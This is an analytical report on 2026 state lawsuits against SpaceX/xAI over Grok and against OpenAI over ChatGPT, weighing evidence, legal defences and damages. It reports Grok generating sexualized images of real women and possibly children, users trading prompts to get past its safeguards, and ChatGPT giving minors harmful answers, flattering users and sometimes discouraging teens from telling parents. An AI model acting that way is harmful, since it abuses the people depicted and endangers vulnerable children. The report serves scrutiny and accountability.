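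If xAI improved its detection in January, when regulators in several countries were watching it, its reports would have gone up even if users' behaviour had stayed the same. A report can also describe an attempt that a safeguard blocked. In 2025 NCMEC received over 30,000 reports of users trying to create AI-generated CSAM by uploading a file and typing a request, a category that covers attempts whether or not they succeeded. Nobody has published a breakdown of xAI's reports into blocked attempts, finished images and existing abuse material that users uploaded.

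The combined series also includes everything that X reported about ordinary posts and accounts. Fernández wrote that xAI had submitted over 127,000 reports in 2026 by 22 April. Even if it had sent nearly all of them in January, X Corp. would still account for more than 90,000 of that month's total. No such breakdown exists for December, so it is impossible to tell which company was responsible for the increase. Grok also did not produce all the AI-generated sexual material on X. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, Marsh argues that the network's problem with such images extends well beyond Grok, and that X blocked the group's research into it.

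The corrected reports could also have inflated January's total if xAI sent some of them early that month and NCMEC counted them as new. One extra report for each of the 28,255 users would account for more than a quarter of the increase. No source shows that this happened, and xAI may have resubmitted most of them in December, or in a way that didn't affect the count. Oregon should find out before relying heavily on the comparison.

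Such totals can be very misleading, as Amazon's reports show. Its AI division submitted about 1.1 million reports in 2025, far more than xAI. After human review, the company concluded that 99.6 percent were false positives and 4,376 were confirmed CSAM, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Those reports concerned material in AI training data, so xAI's error rate may be very different. To measure abuse involving Grok, the states would need to know how many cases were confirmed and which tool was used in each.

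The CyberTipline evidence is much better at showing what xAI knew. The company wrote the reports, so it can hardly deny that it knew in 2025 that people were using its products in ways that looked like child exploitation. But the law requires companies to report what they become aware of, and if a large number of reports becomes the main evidence in a lawsuit, other companies may decide to look less carefully.

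### Tests of Grok after January

X's January restrictions changed what the @Grok account posted. In an update to its earlier work, AI Forensics (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half at the end of December to below 10 percent on 13 and 14 January. Most of that fall came before X's announcement of 14 January, so the paywall and other changes that week probably explain it. Grok could still generate sexualized images of individuals on 20 January.

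Around that time, Conger and colleagues found that the account by then refused most requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. This is the closest to a direct test of X's promise about "revealing clothing", and the result is ambiguous because people can disagree about whether a one-piece bathing suit is revealing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported a clearer failure in the app, which still undressed people in photographs, although X's promise did not cover the app.

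Tests by Reuters in February, findings by NBC News in April, and an academic study of Grok's public replies in February and March show that the problem continued past the winter. Months after the January announcement, WIRED found explicit, photorealistic images of famous women among users' public creations on Grok. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that xAI removed the links WIRED had found. WIRED's finding is useful because it shows that ordinary users were making and sharing such images, whereas a journalist's test shows that Grok can produce them.

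None of this evidence shows how often Grok's safeguards fail. A tester who gets through once proves that a safeguard can fail, but not whether it stops 99 requests out of 100 or none. A better test would put the same large set of requests to Grok at regular intervals, on X and in the app, and count the refusals. Without such a test, nobody outside the company can say how much safer Grok became between January and November.

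The published tests are also getting old for a product that changes every few months. The states allege that Grok can still produce nonconsensual images, and a judge considering an injunction will want to know whether it can. Most of the public evidence for this allegation dates from the first half of the year. The tests by staff in Jones's office may be more recent, and the states would be wise to have an independent expert repeat them shortly before any hearing.

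### From harm to intent and deception

Even the most cautious count, 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, is evidence of harm on a very large scale. But the figures are worldwide, while the lawsuits concern Virginia and Oregon, and the U.S. share of a worldwide total can be small. According to NCMEC, only 9 percent of CyberTipline reports in 2025 concerned the United States, while 77 percent concerned users abroad and the rest had no known origin. The states will have to show how many of their own residents saw these images, or used X believing they would not see them.

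The evidence on intent is weaker. Duncan quotes Rayfield as saying that SpaceX "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards". The image counts can't prove that, because a company that carelessly rushed out a product could have produced the same numbers as one that wanted the images. The timing is more useful to the states. Grok posted millions of images over more than a week before xAI put the function behind a paywall, and by then the company must have known about them. That shows at least a slow response to a public emergency. But a company that files 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation, however badly, does not look like one that wants its users to make CSAM. The states have a better chance of proving that xAI knew of the risk and accepted it.

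A deception claim depends on whether a particular statement was true when the company made it, and the best published evidence on that comes from two days in January. Silverman reports that on 14 January X's safety account said the company removed high-priority content, including CSAM and nonconsensual nudity. X also reaffirmed its "zero tolerance" policy that day. On 15 January, CCDH found that 29 of the 101 children's images in its sample were still public. If even a few of those 29 were CSAM, and X had already found them or received complaints about them, the states would have a specific assurance that was untrue when X gave it. But X could say it had never promised to remove the images if all 29 showed children in ordinary swimwear. X's moderation records should show which of these accounts is right.

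## How does SpaceX answer, and which legal defences matter?

In a public statement on 23 November, the day Virginia and Oregon sued, SpaceX blamed the users who made the images, saying they had broken its rules and got around its safeguards. By early December journalists had reported no court filing by SpaceX in either case, which is normal because defendants generally have 21 days to respond in Virginia and 30 in Oregon after they receive the complaint. SpaceX has therefore not yet raised any legal defence against the two states. Its arguments can only be predicted, though xAI has already used several of the likely ones elsewhere. Section 230 matters most, because it could end a case before trial. The First Amendment is more likely to limit what the states can win than to defeat their main claim.

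### The statement of 23 November

The company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", whether real or AI-generated, and said it had no place on X or in Grok. It said the same of explicit images of real people made without their consent. According to the full text that Silverman quotes, the people who tried to make such material with Grok Imagine were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". When some of them succeeded "earlier this year", the company says it "acted promptly" to tighten its protections. It says that classifiers, programs that sort permitted from forbidden content, now check every prompt before Grok generates an image and every output afterwards.

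The ban on this content is real, but it is a limited defence for SpaceX because the states allege that the companies announced strict rules and did not enforce them. A stricter rule may therefore have been more misleading.

The point about circumvention is true of some users, and Virginia itself alleges that people traded prompts for getting past Grok's restrictions. But it poorly describes the winter surge, when a user could reply to a woman's photograph, ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and get the picture. Most users had very little to circumvent if, as Virginia alleges in its complaint, quoted by The Record, weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature" for these companies.

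A British case may further undermine the company's account. Jess Asato, the member of Parliament who is suing over sexualized Grok images of her, says the company admits that it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details", according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). This is an opponent's description of the company's written defence, dated 29 October, so it calls for some caution. If it is accurate, the company's software, not the user, added some of the explicit detail.

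"Promptly" also overstates how fast the company acted. X announced its ban on bikini edits two weeks after the surge began. That would be quick for retraining a model, but the company could have switched off photo editing while it worked on a better solution. Dupré (2026) recalls in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Musk at first laughed at the images and praised X's user growth during the surge.

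The company's best point is its classifiers, which check both prompts and outputs, because Oregon says Grok lacked such a system. But the company did not say when it introduced them, so Oregon could still be right that Grok lacked them in December. The company also described its protections as "designed to refuse" explicit images, which does not establish how often they work. The word "explicit" leaves out bikini pictures, which X promised in January to stop.

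xAI gave some figures on its enforcement against users while it was challenging a Minnesota law. By its own count for 2026, it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the CyberTipline's operator, leading to at least 244 arrests, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). The company had told Senator Grassley that it made over 127,000 reports by 22 April alone, so the two totals presumably count different things. The arrests are a real achievement. They do not answer the states, who say the company should have stopped Grok from making the images in the first place.

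In its statement of 23 November, SpaceX did not respond to the charge that it deceived consumers, and it gave the public a new assurance about Grok's safety. If an expert for the states can still get Grok to produce explicit images of real people, the statement may become evidence against the company.

### Section 230

Under Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user libels someone on X, for example, the victim can sue the user but not X. The protection does not apply if the service is itself responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. Companies usually raise this defence at the start of a case, and a judge who accepts it can dismiss the case before the plaintiffs see any internal documents.

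SpaceX would probably argue that Grok is a neutral tool, like an ordinary photo editor, and that the user supplies whatever makes the picture unlawful by choosing the photograph and writing the request. The company has already made a similar argument in London under British data protection law, saying it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts".

The states can reply that Grok itself creates the unlawful part of the image. A user types a few words, and Grok generates a body that was not in the photograph. In a 2008 case against the housing site Roommates.com, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a service loses its protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The nudity is what makes a fake nude unlawful, and Grok adds it. Grok also published the results on X from an account that the company controls. Jane Doe's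 *Class Action Complaint* (2026), a private suit filed in California on the day of the attorneys general's letter, also attributes the "undressing" of women and girls to Grok itself.

No court seems to have directly decided whether Section 230 covers an image that a company's own AI generated, but the wording of the law favours the states. SpaceX's argument is much stronger for fakes that people made with other programs and then posted on X, because those are other people's content.

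The states can also avoid the question of who created the images, because they are suing over assurances that X and xAI wrote themselves. The same western appeals court accepted this distinction in 2024 in a case against Yolo, an anonymous messaging app. Yolo had told users that it had "no tolerance" for abusive behaviour and would unmask and ban harassers. The court allowed the claim that Yolo had misrepresented its policy to proceed, but held that Section 230 barred the claims that the app was defectively designed. The Richmond court likewise found that Section 230 did not bar Virginia's case against TikTok when it let that case proceed in 2025.

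Not every judge agrees. On 28 September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action accusing Google of falsely advertising its Play Store as safe when it was full of cryptocurrency scam apps. The judge held that Section 230 barred the claims but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. Companies in Google's position commonly argue that they could keep a promise of safety only by screening what others upload, and that Section 230 does not let a court impose that duty indirectly.

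SpaceX will probably cite this decision, the most worrying one for the states. They can answer that outside developers made the scam apps, while Grok made the pictures. Virginia and Oregon would be wise to connect every false assurance they allege to images from Grok, because "zero tolerance" on X also covers material unrelated to Grok.

The Yolo decision suggests that Section 230 is a bigger obstacle for Oregon than for Virginia, because Oregon's unconscionability claim is closer to the design claims that the court rejected in that case. To succeed on that claim, Oregon would need to win the argument about who created the images.

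### What xAI argued in Colorado

A state that restricts speech because of its content must usually show that it has a compelling reason and has gone no further than necessary. But the First Amendment does not protect false advertising or sexual abuse material made with real children. Judges have only begun to consider whether AI output is speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold at an early stage that a Character.AI chatbot's messages were speech, in a case about the suicide of a teenager who had used the chatbot.

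xAI set out its own view of the question on 9 April 2026, when it sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. It wanted to block a 2024 law on AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, such as who gets a job or a mortgage. The law required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how such a system treats people or affects them. Violations could cost $20,000 each.

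xAI argued that developing a model is itself a form of expression. According to PPC Land (2026), it told the court that every choice of training data, system prompt and guardrail reflected its editorial judgment and its values. Complying with the law would mean retraining or restricting Grok, and therefore changing what Grok said. xAI also objected to the law's disclosure rules, which it said would force it to speak about a contested subject in Colorado's terms. Law360's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026) quotes its accusation that Colorado wanted to embed "the State's preferred views" in AI systems.

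No judge ruled on this argument, but xAI got much of what it wanted. *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the company asked for an injunction before the law took effect on 30 June. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side in late April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* explains that Colorado's legislature was already considering changes to the law, and that Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to put the case on hold. A magistrate judge agreed. Under the order, xAI could ask for an injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days of Colorado's adopting new rules or a new law (HR Dive, 2026).

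Colorado then repealed the law and replaced it on 14 May with one that companies must obey from 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The lawsuit was still open and enforcement still on hold in October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

The Colorado argument would be awkward for SpaceX in the Grok cases, because if each guardrail expresses the company's values, so does the decision to leave one out. Virginia and Oregon make a similar point when they call Grok's weak safeguards a choice.

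SpaceX's Colorado argument that Grok's output is the company's own speech also conflicts with a Section 230 defence, for which the company must say that the images are users' content. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia used similar reasoning against TikTok, holding that Section 230 did not protect the app's recommendations because they were TikTok's own expression. Defendants may argue inconsistent positions in the alternative, and often do, but the states can quote each argument against the other.

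### Minnesota's ban on nudification

xAI's more recent case against Minnesota is much closer to the subject of the two lawsuits. In May Minnesota enacted the first state ban on "nudification", which applies to companies that let people make such images. They may not let users create a realistic image showing an intimate body part that did not appear in the original photograph of an identifiable person. The maximum penalty is $500,000 per violation, two hundred times Virginia's limit under its consumer law. xAI calculated that 100,000 images could cost a company $50 billion.

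xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. It said the law covered far more than abuse, including pictures of shirtless men, harmless swimwear and satire. One of its examples was an AI picture of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. This is a better argument than xAI's reputation might suggest. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, notes that two free-speech groups, including the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, thought some of the law's language went too far. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which has little sympathy for the company, also found the law too broad.

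Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block the law. The docket summary in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows that Frank relied mainly on xAI's delay of nearly three months after the governor signed the bill, and did not consider whether xAI was likely to win on free speech. In the second ruling, on 4 September, Frank found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and did not dispute the state's interest in curbing these images. Frank also repeated the estimate of three million sexualized images given in testimony to the legislature, without testing it.

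xAI appealed, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, put the law on hold until it decides the appeal. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI had told the court that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against sexualized images of real people. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Judges normally consider who is likely to win before they grant such an order, so they may have seen some merit in xAI's argument. But the order does not bind courts in Virginia or Oregon, and nobody can tell from it which part of the argument persuaded them.

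| State | Law that xAI challenged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California | Disclosure of AI training data | Judge refused an injunction in March 2026; xAI appealed |
| Colorado | Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | All sides agreed to a pause in April; Colorado replaced the law in May |
| Minnesota | Ban on nudification tools | Judge refused an injunction in September; appeals court suspended the law in October |

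In all three cases, xAI challenged a law written for AI. Virginia and Oregon are using general laws against deceiving customers, and a state may punish a false statement about a product even if the product generates speech. The Richmond court rejected TikTok's First Amendment defence, although only at an early stage. SpaceX is therefore unlikely to defeat the basic deception claim with a First Amendment defence.

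A free-speech defence has a better chance of limiting the remedy. An order to stop making false assurances raises no serious free-speech problem. An order that Grok must refuse certain requests looks more like Minnesota's law, and SpaceX could say that such an order would also block lawful pictures, such as satire of politicians. Oregon's unconscionability claim is open to the same objection, because it targets what Grok can do. The states could reduce this risk by asking for a narrow order that covers only sexual edits of photographs of real people and sexual images of children.

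### Were the assurances specific enough?

SpaceX could also argue that it never promised anything definite. Consumer law distinguishes factual claims from puffery, which is praise too general for a reasonable customer to rely on. For example, "the best coffee in town" is puffery, but "contains no caffeine" is a factual claim because a laboratory can check it.

On this view, "zero tolerance" expresses an attitude. Every big social network has a similar policy, and few people take it to mean that the network contains no forbidden material. This argument could work reasonably well against the slogan alone. The states will answer that the slogan came with detailed rules about what Grok and X did not allow, and later with the more specific January announcement. A judge could therefore dismiss the claim based on the slogan and let the rest of the case proceed.

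A recent ruling against Meta is somewhat encouraging for Virginia. Virginia sued Meta in 2023, partly under the same consumer law, alleging that the company assured parents and children that Facebook and Instagram were safe while knowing about features that harmed young users. Meta asked a federal court in California for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. According to the Virginia Attorney General's *ICYMI* announcement of 8 July 2026, the court denied the request in full and sent the claims of Virginia and the other states to a trial due to open in August.

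The Meta decision counts for more than the TikTok ruling in one respect, because Meta made its request after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas the judge in TikTok's case had to assume that Virginia's allegations were true. So claims about safety assurances under Virginia's law can reach a jury. But the announcement does not give the court's reasoning, and it is unclear whether Meta argued that its assurances were too vague. Virginia also had almost three years to build its case against Meta, and it has only begun to demand evidence from SpaceX.

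### Who was deceived?

Many of the people Grok digitally undressed had never used it, and some had no account on X. SpaceX will probably argue that an assurance cannot deceive someone who never read it, and that the states are using a consumer law to punish harm to people who were not customers. This is a fair criticism of consumer law, but it mostly fails as a defence because Virginia's attorney general is suing over what the companies told X's account holders, whether or not Grok undressed them.

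SpaceX would do better to ask whether account holders noticed the rules. In August 2026 a federal judge in California held that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give users reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms. The judge therefore refused to transfer a user's privacy case to Texas, where the terms say disputes should be heard, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

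That decision creates problems for both sides. SpaceX says that offenders deliberately violated its terms of service, which is harder to maintain if its screens barely drew attention to them. Still, people don't need to read the terms to know that making sexual images of children is wrong. For the states, the problem is that consumers who never noticed the terms can hardly have relied on the promises in them. The ruling was about Grok's own platform, so the states can partly avoid this problem by citing X's public announcements and advertising. They may also argue that the law forbids a misleading practice even if they can't name anyone who read and believed the statement.

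### Texas, federal court and Washington

In the private cases over Grok, xAI has put considerable effort into contesting where the cases are heard and whether plaintiffs must be named. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over Grok images of her. xAI then sued her in Texas, arguing that she had broken its terms of service by suing elsewhere (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). In a proposed class action in California, a judge let the women suing over Grok deepfakes remain anonymous (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). On 28 September a judge also refused to pause the class action or transfer it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). These decisions did not settle whether xAI is liable, and Baltimore's case against the same companies does not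 seem to have produced a ruling on the main defences either.

The terms of service will not let SpaceX move the cases to Texas this time, because Virginia and Oregon never agreed to them and are enforcing their own laws. SpaceX may instead try to remove the cases to federal court, which it must generally do within 30 days of receiving the complaint. A defence based on Section 230 or the First Amendment is not enough for removal, because the federal question has to arise from the states' claims. SpaceX could argue that those claims depend on the federal definition of child sexual abuse material, but the states would answer that they need to prove only that the companies misled consumers under state law.

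Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggests that the states would have the advantage. Florida too sued under consumer protection law, and in September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

SpaceX could also argue pre-emption, meaning that federal law overrides state law. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March the White House asked Congress for a single national standard, which Congress had not enacted by April. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and both consumer laws date from the 1970s, so they are an odd fit for a campaign against AI regulation. According to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, a further federal proposal in July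 singled out Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

The Justice Department is a more realistic source of help. It supported xAI in Minnesota and Colorado, and it can submit its views to state courts. It is not reported to have done so in the Grok cases, and it might hesitate to defend a company accused of deceiving the public about child sexual abuse material.

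SpaceX might also revive xAI's argument that Colorado was trying to regulate business in other states. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists this among the company's constitutional claims. An order to redesign Grok for the whole country would be open to that objection, but an order limited to users in Virginia or Oregon would largely avoid it. SpaceX would struggle to argue that such a limit was technically impossible, because X promised in January to block some of Grok's functions only in places where the images were illegal.

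## How does Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI compare?

Oregon sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, six days before it sued SpaceX. It filed both cases in the same court under the Unlawful Trade Practices Act (UTPA), and in both it accuses the company of falsely calling its product safe. The OpenAI case fits a law about misleading consumers better, because the children who use ChatGPT and their parents are the people OpenAI was trying to reassure. But Oregon will find it harder to prove what ChatGPT did to them. It is asking for at least $2.035 billion in damages.

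### Oregon's allegations about ChatGPT

Rayfield announced the suit on 17 November. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026), he said OpenAI knew ChatGPT was harming children, had not meaningfully fixed the problem, and had misled the public about the chatbot's safety. His office cited studies in which ChatGPT gave children harmful answers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. It also linked ChatGPT to suicides by young people and violence by children against others, and said the chatbot's humanlike manner makes vulnerable children emotionally dependent on it.

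According to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), Oregon's 53-page complaint alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT lacked the guardrails to protect minors but kept marketing it to them. OpenAI lets children use ChatGPT from the age of 13 with a parent or guardian's consent, but Oregon says the company often fails to confirm that consent.

Oregon also criticizes ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stronger guardrails and parental controls that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. Parents can link their account to their child's to receive safety alerts. The state says children can easily bypass these safeguards, and that parents received no alert when a child asked about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or mental health. Linking is also optional, and parents receive no alerts if the accounts aren't linked.

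The most detailed public evidence comes from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families. Oregon's complaint cites its tests, and *Oregon Says ChatGPT's Teen Safety Tools Don't Work* (Megaw, 2026) reports the results. Accounts registered to adults did not reliably switch to the teen protections, even when the tester told ChatGPT they were 13. More than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account produced no alerts at first, although accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did produce some.

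The testers also used parent-linked accounts for 13-year-olds to send 201 messages that called for a crisis response. ChatGPT encouraged the child to talk to a trusted adult in 94 percent of these tests. It offered a crisis or medical resource in 74 percent and named a crisis hotline in only 23 percent.

Both sides can use these figures. In roughly 52 of the 201 tests, the chatbot gave no professional resource to a child who seemed to be in crisis, even though the accounts were linked to a parent, where protection should be strongest. But it recommended a trusted adult 94 percent of the time, so it plainly has some safeguards, and test messages don't show how often real children get a bad answer.

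The missing alerts are probably worse for OpenAI than the missing hotlines. Parents link accounts because OpenAI offered to tell them when something is wrong. The system may need some history before it can recognise a risk, but few parents would guess that, and the first message about suicide may be the one that matters. The tests are also of limited use to Oregon because they covered a product launched in August, so they provide little evidence about whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were true.

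### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company would keep working with experts and building safeguards, and mentioned its parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. OPB reported that the statement was nearly identical to the one OpenAI issued when other states sued in October. Pusateri also said OpenAI wanted policies "that apply to the entire AI industry and not just one company". Oregon's suit against SpaceX the following week makes it harder for OpenAI to complain that the state singled it out.

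The October statement was a little bolder. In Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI calls its protections for young users "industry-leading" and says many other AI products lack them, but concedes that no system can be perfect. That concession helps OpenAI against a deception claim, because a company that admits its safeguards sometimes fail has promised less. It would help much more if parents had seen it when deciding whether to let their children use ChatGPT.

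OpenAI's public statements about these lawsuits don't blame users, whereas SpaceX's reply to the Grok suits mostly does. This is partly a difference in manners, but the cases also differ. A man who asks Grok to undress a colleague is doing something wrong, while a suicidal 13-year-old is not, and the most OpenAI could say against the child is that some children lie about their age.

### No single incident in Oregon

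Rayfield told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit. He said it arose from incidents across the country and from his office's concern that technology was moving faster than consumer protection.

Reporters asked Rayfield whether OpenAI's products played any part in two attacks at Oregon schools. In September, a student released toxic chemicals at a high school in Portland, and in October, a teenager shot and killed three children and a teacher at an elementary school in Bend. An earlier version of OPB's report says that multiple sources linked the Bend attacker to online extremist groups, and that prosecutors blamed such groups for influencing the Portland student. Rayfield declined to answer, citing the ongoing investigation, and no public information connects ChatGPT with either attack.

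The lack of an Oregon incident hardly matters for the deception claim. If OpenAI told parents in Oregon that ChatGPT was safer than it was, the state can object before any child there is harmed. The lack of an incident is a bigger problem for the damages claim, because the $2.035 billion is supposed to make up for losses in Oregon.

### The eight lawsuits of October

Oregon sued OpenAI after Florida, which in June 2026 became the first state to do so. The Florida Attorney General's Office accused the company of deceptive and dangerous practices and sought damages on behalf of the state's residents. Florida prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation after reading chat logs between ChatGPT and the suspect in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

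On 14 October eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, but they coordinated and hired the same lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies large identical passages in the complaints. Virginia and Oregon used much the same method against SpaceX a few weeks later.

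The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They say ChatGPT has promoted or assisted suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also say OpenAI made its models flatter users and imitate human emotion so that people would depend on them, and that it collected children's data without proper consent.

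Some claims differ from state to state. Arizona says ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). Montana added a claim under its privacy law. Iowa brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. For that count, the states relied on OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

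The states' account of OpenAI's assurances is unusually broad. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states allege a façade of safety that includes OpenAI's largely abandoned nonprofit status, its pledge to use more of its computing power for safety research, and the age ratings it gave its app. The research pledge is specific enough for a court to check whether OpenAI broke it, but few parents chose the app for homework help because of that pledge.

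The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). It is hard to see how a misleading statement about a chatbot would justify that restriction. Oregon's suit, as reported, is more modest and concerns only children, which should make it easier to try.

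Of the eight attorneys general, all but Arizona's Kris Mayes are Republicans. The two who sued SpaceX are both Democrats. Arizona, Idaho and Kansas had all signed the January letter to xAI, so attorneys general from both parties were concerned about Grok, though only Democrats have sued over it.

These suits came after Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. That settlement ended the trial over teenage social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. It shows why attorneys general like this kind of lawsuit, but not that their legal theory is right, because Meta settled before a verdict.

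### Warnings before the lawsuit

OpenAI had a warning comparable to the one xAI received about Grok, and in some ways a better one. It was among the thirteen companies that received the December 2025 letter about chatbot conversations from 42 attorneys general. Rayfield, who was one of the 42, sued OpenAI over the same subject eleven months later. However, no group of 35 attorneys general is known to have written to OpenAI alone about child safety.

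The January letter went only to xAI and made four specific demands, so Oregon can compare those demands with what the company did. A letter to thirteen companies is easier for each of them to treat as general advice.

Letitia James, New York's attorney general, sent OpenAI a subpoena on 12 June 2026, acting for a coalition of 42 states, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Unlike the January letter to xAI, the subpoena was a formal demand for information, which gave it more legal force. The states asked how ChatGPT treats minors and how OpenAI keeps users engaged. They also asked about "sycophancy", the tendency of a chatbot to tell people what they want to hear. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was cooperating.

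Oregon's part in that investigation is unknown. TNW (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to say which states were involved. The number 42 matches the December letter, but that may be a coincidence.

Two other contacts between states and OpenAI are weaker parallels. In September 2025 California's Rob Bonta discussed harm to children with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI may cite that as a sign of good faith. In August 2026 a coalition of states wrote to OpenAI, but the letter was about tests that had led to hacking, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The states demanded that OpenAI stop those tests until it could run them responsibly.

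OpenAI and SpaceX would also struggle to say that they didn't expect Oregon to apply an old consumer law to AI. In December 2024, the month X built Grok into its network, Rayfield's predecessor, Ellen Rosenblum, said that it would. She wrote in the Oregon Department of Justice's *What you should know about how Oregon’s laws may affect your company’s* (2024) that anyone who thought AI was completely unregulated in Oregon should "think again!" The document listed the UTPA first among the relevant laws.

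### What the $2.035 billion is for

The state's announcement calls the case a "$2.035 billion legal action", a phrase that doesn't specify what the money is for. OPB and Megaw both describe it as damages, meaning compensation for loss. Megaw adds that this is a minimum and that Oregon is separately requesting civil penalties for each wilful violation, so the total could be much higher.

Oregon is reported to be seeking penalties on top of the $2.035 billion, so that figure probably doesn't come from counting violations. It does equal exactly 81,400 times the state's maximum penalty of $25,000 for each wilful violation, and 81,400 would be a believable number of teenage ChatGPT users in a state with roughly a quarter of a million residents aged 13 to 17. But every whole number of millions is divisible by 25,000, so the exact division isn't evidence that the state calculated the figure this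 way.

How Oregon reached the figure has not been reported, and the two accounts differ on whose loss it represents. OPB writes that OpenAI would compensate Oregonians, while Megaw reports that the state itself has suffered financial harm and expects further expenses in dealing with it. Compensation for residents would go to families, while money for the state would presumably cover public services such as mental health care. Oregon would then have to show how much of that spending was due to ChatGPT rather than to other causes of teenagers' unhappiness.

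The amount is very large compared with similar cases. In March, juries in New Mexico and California awarded a combined $381 million against Meta and Google over social media addiction in minors, according to TNW. Oregon alone wants more than five times that from one company. Oregon has a little over 1 percent of the US population, so if every state claimed the same amount per resident, the claims against OpenAI would total roughly $160 billion, about nine times what Meta agreed to pay in August. Oregon may well regard its figure as an opening position for settlement talks.

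The Grok complaint contains no comparable figure, only the formal valuation of more than $1 million. Oregon has claimed damages against OpenAI but apparently not in the Grok case, so the difference between the figures doesn't show that the state thinks ChatGPT did far more harm than Grok.

The difference may reflect which amounts are easier to calculate in each case. *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* (Nanguneri, 2026) reports that Oregon wants the company to give up any profits it made from Grok. That claim depends on what the company gained, and Grok subscriptions have a price and a date. Damages depend on what other people lost, which is hard to put a dollar figure on for most of the people in Grok's pictures. With ChatGPT, the losses may be easier to calculate than the gains, because many children pay OpenAI nothing, while treating a child after a crisis can be very expensive.

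### The two Oregon cases side by side

| | Oregon's case against OpenAI | Oregon's case against SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 17 November 2026 | 23 November 2026 |
| Court | Multnomah County Circuit Court | Multnomah County Circuit Court |
| Law | UTPA | UTPA |
| State initiative | Keeping Kids Safe | Keeping Kids Safe |
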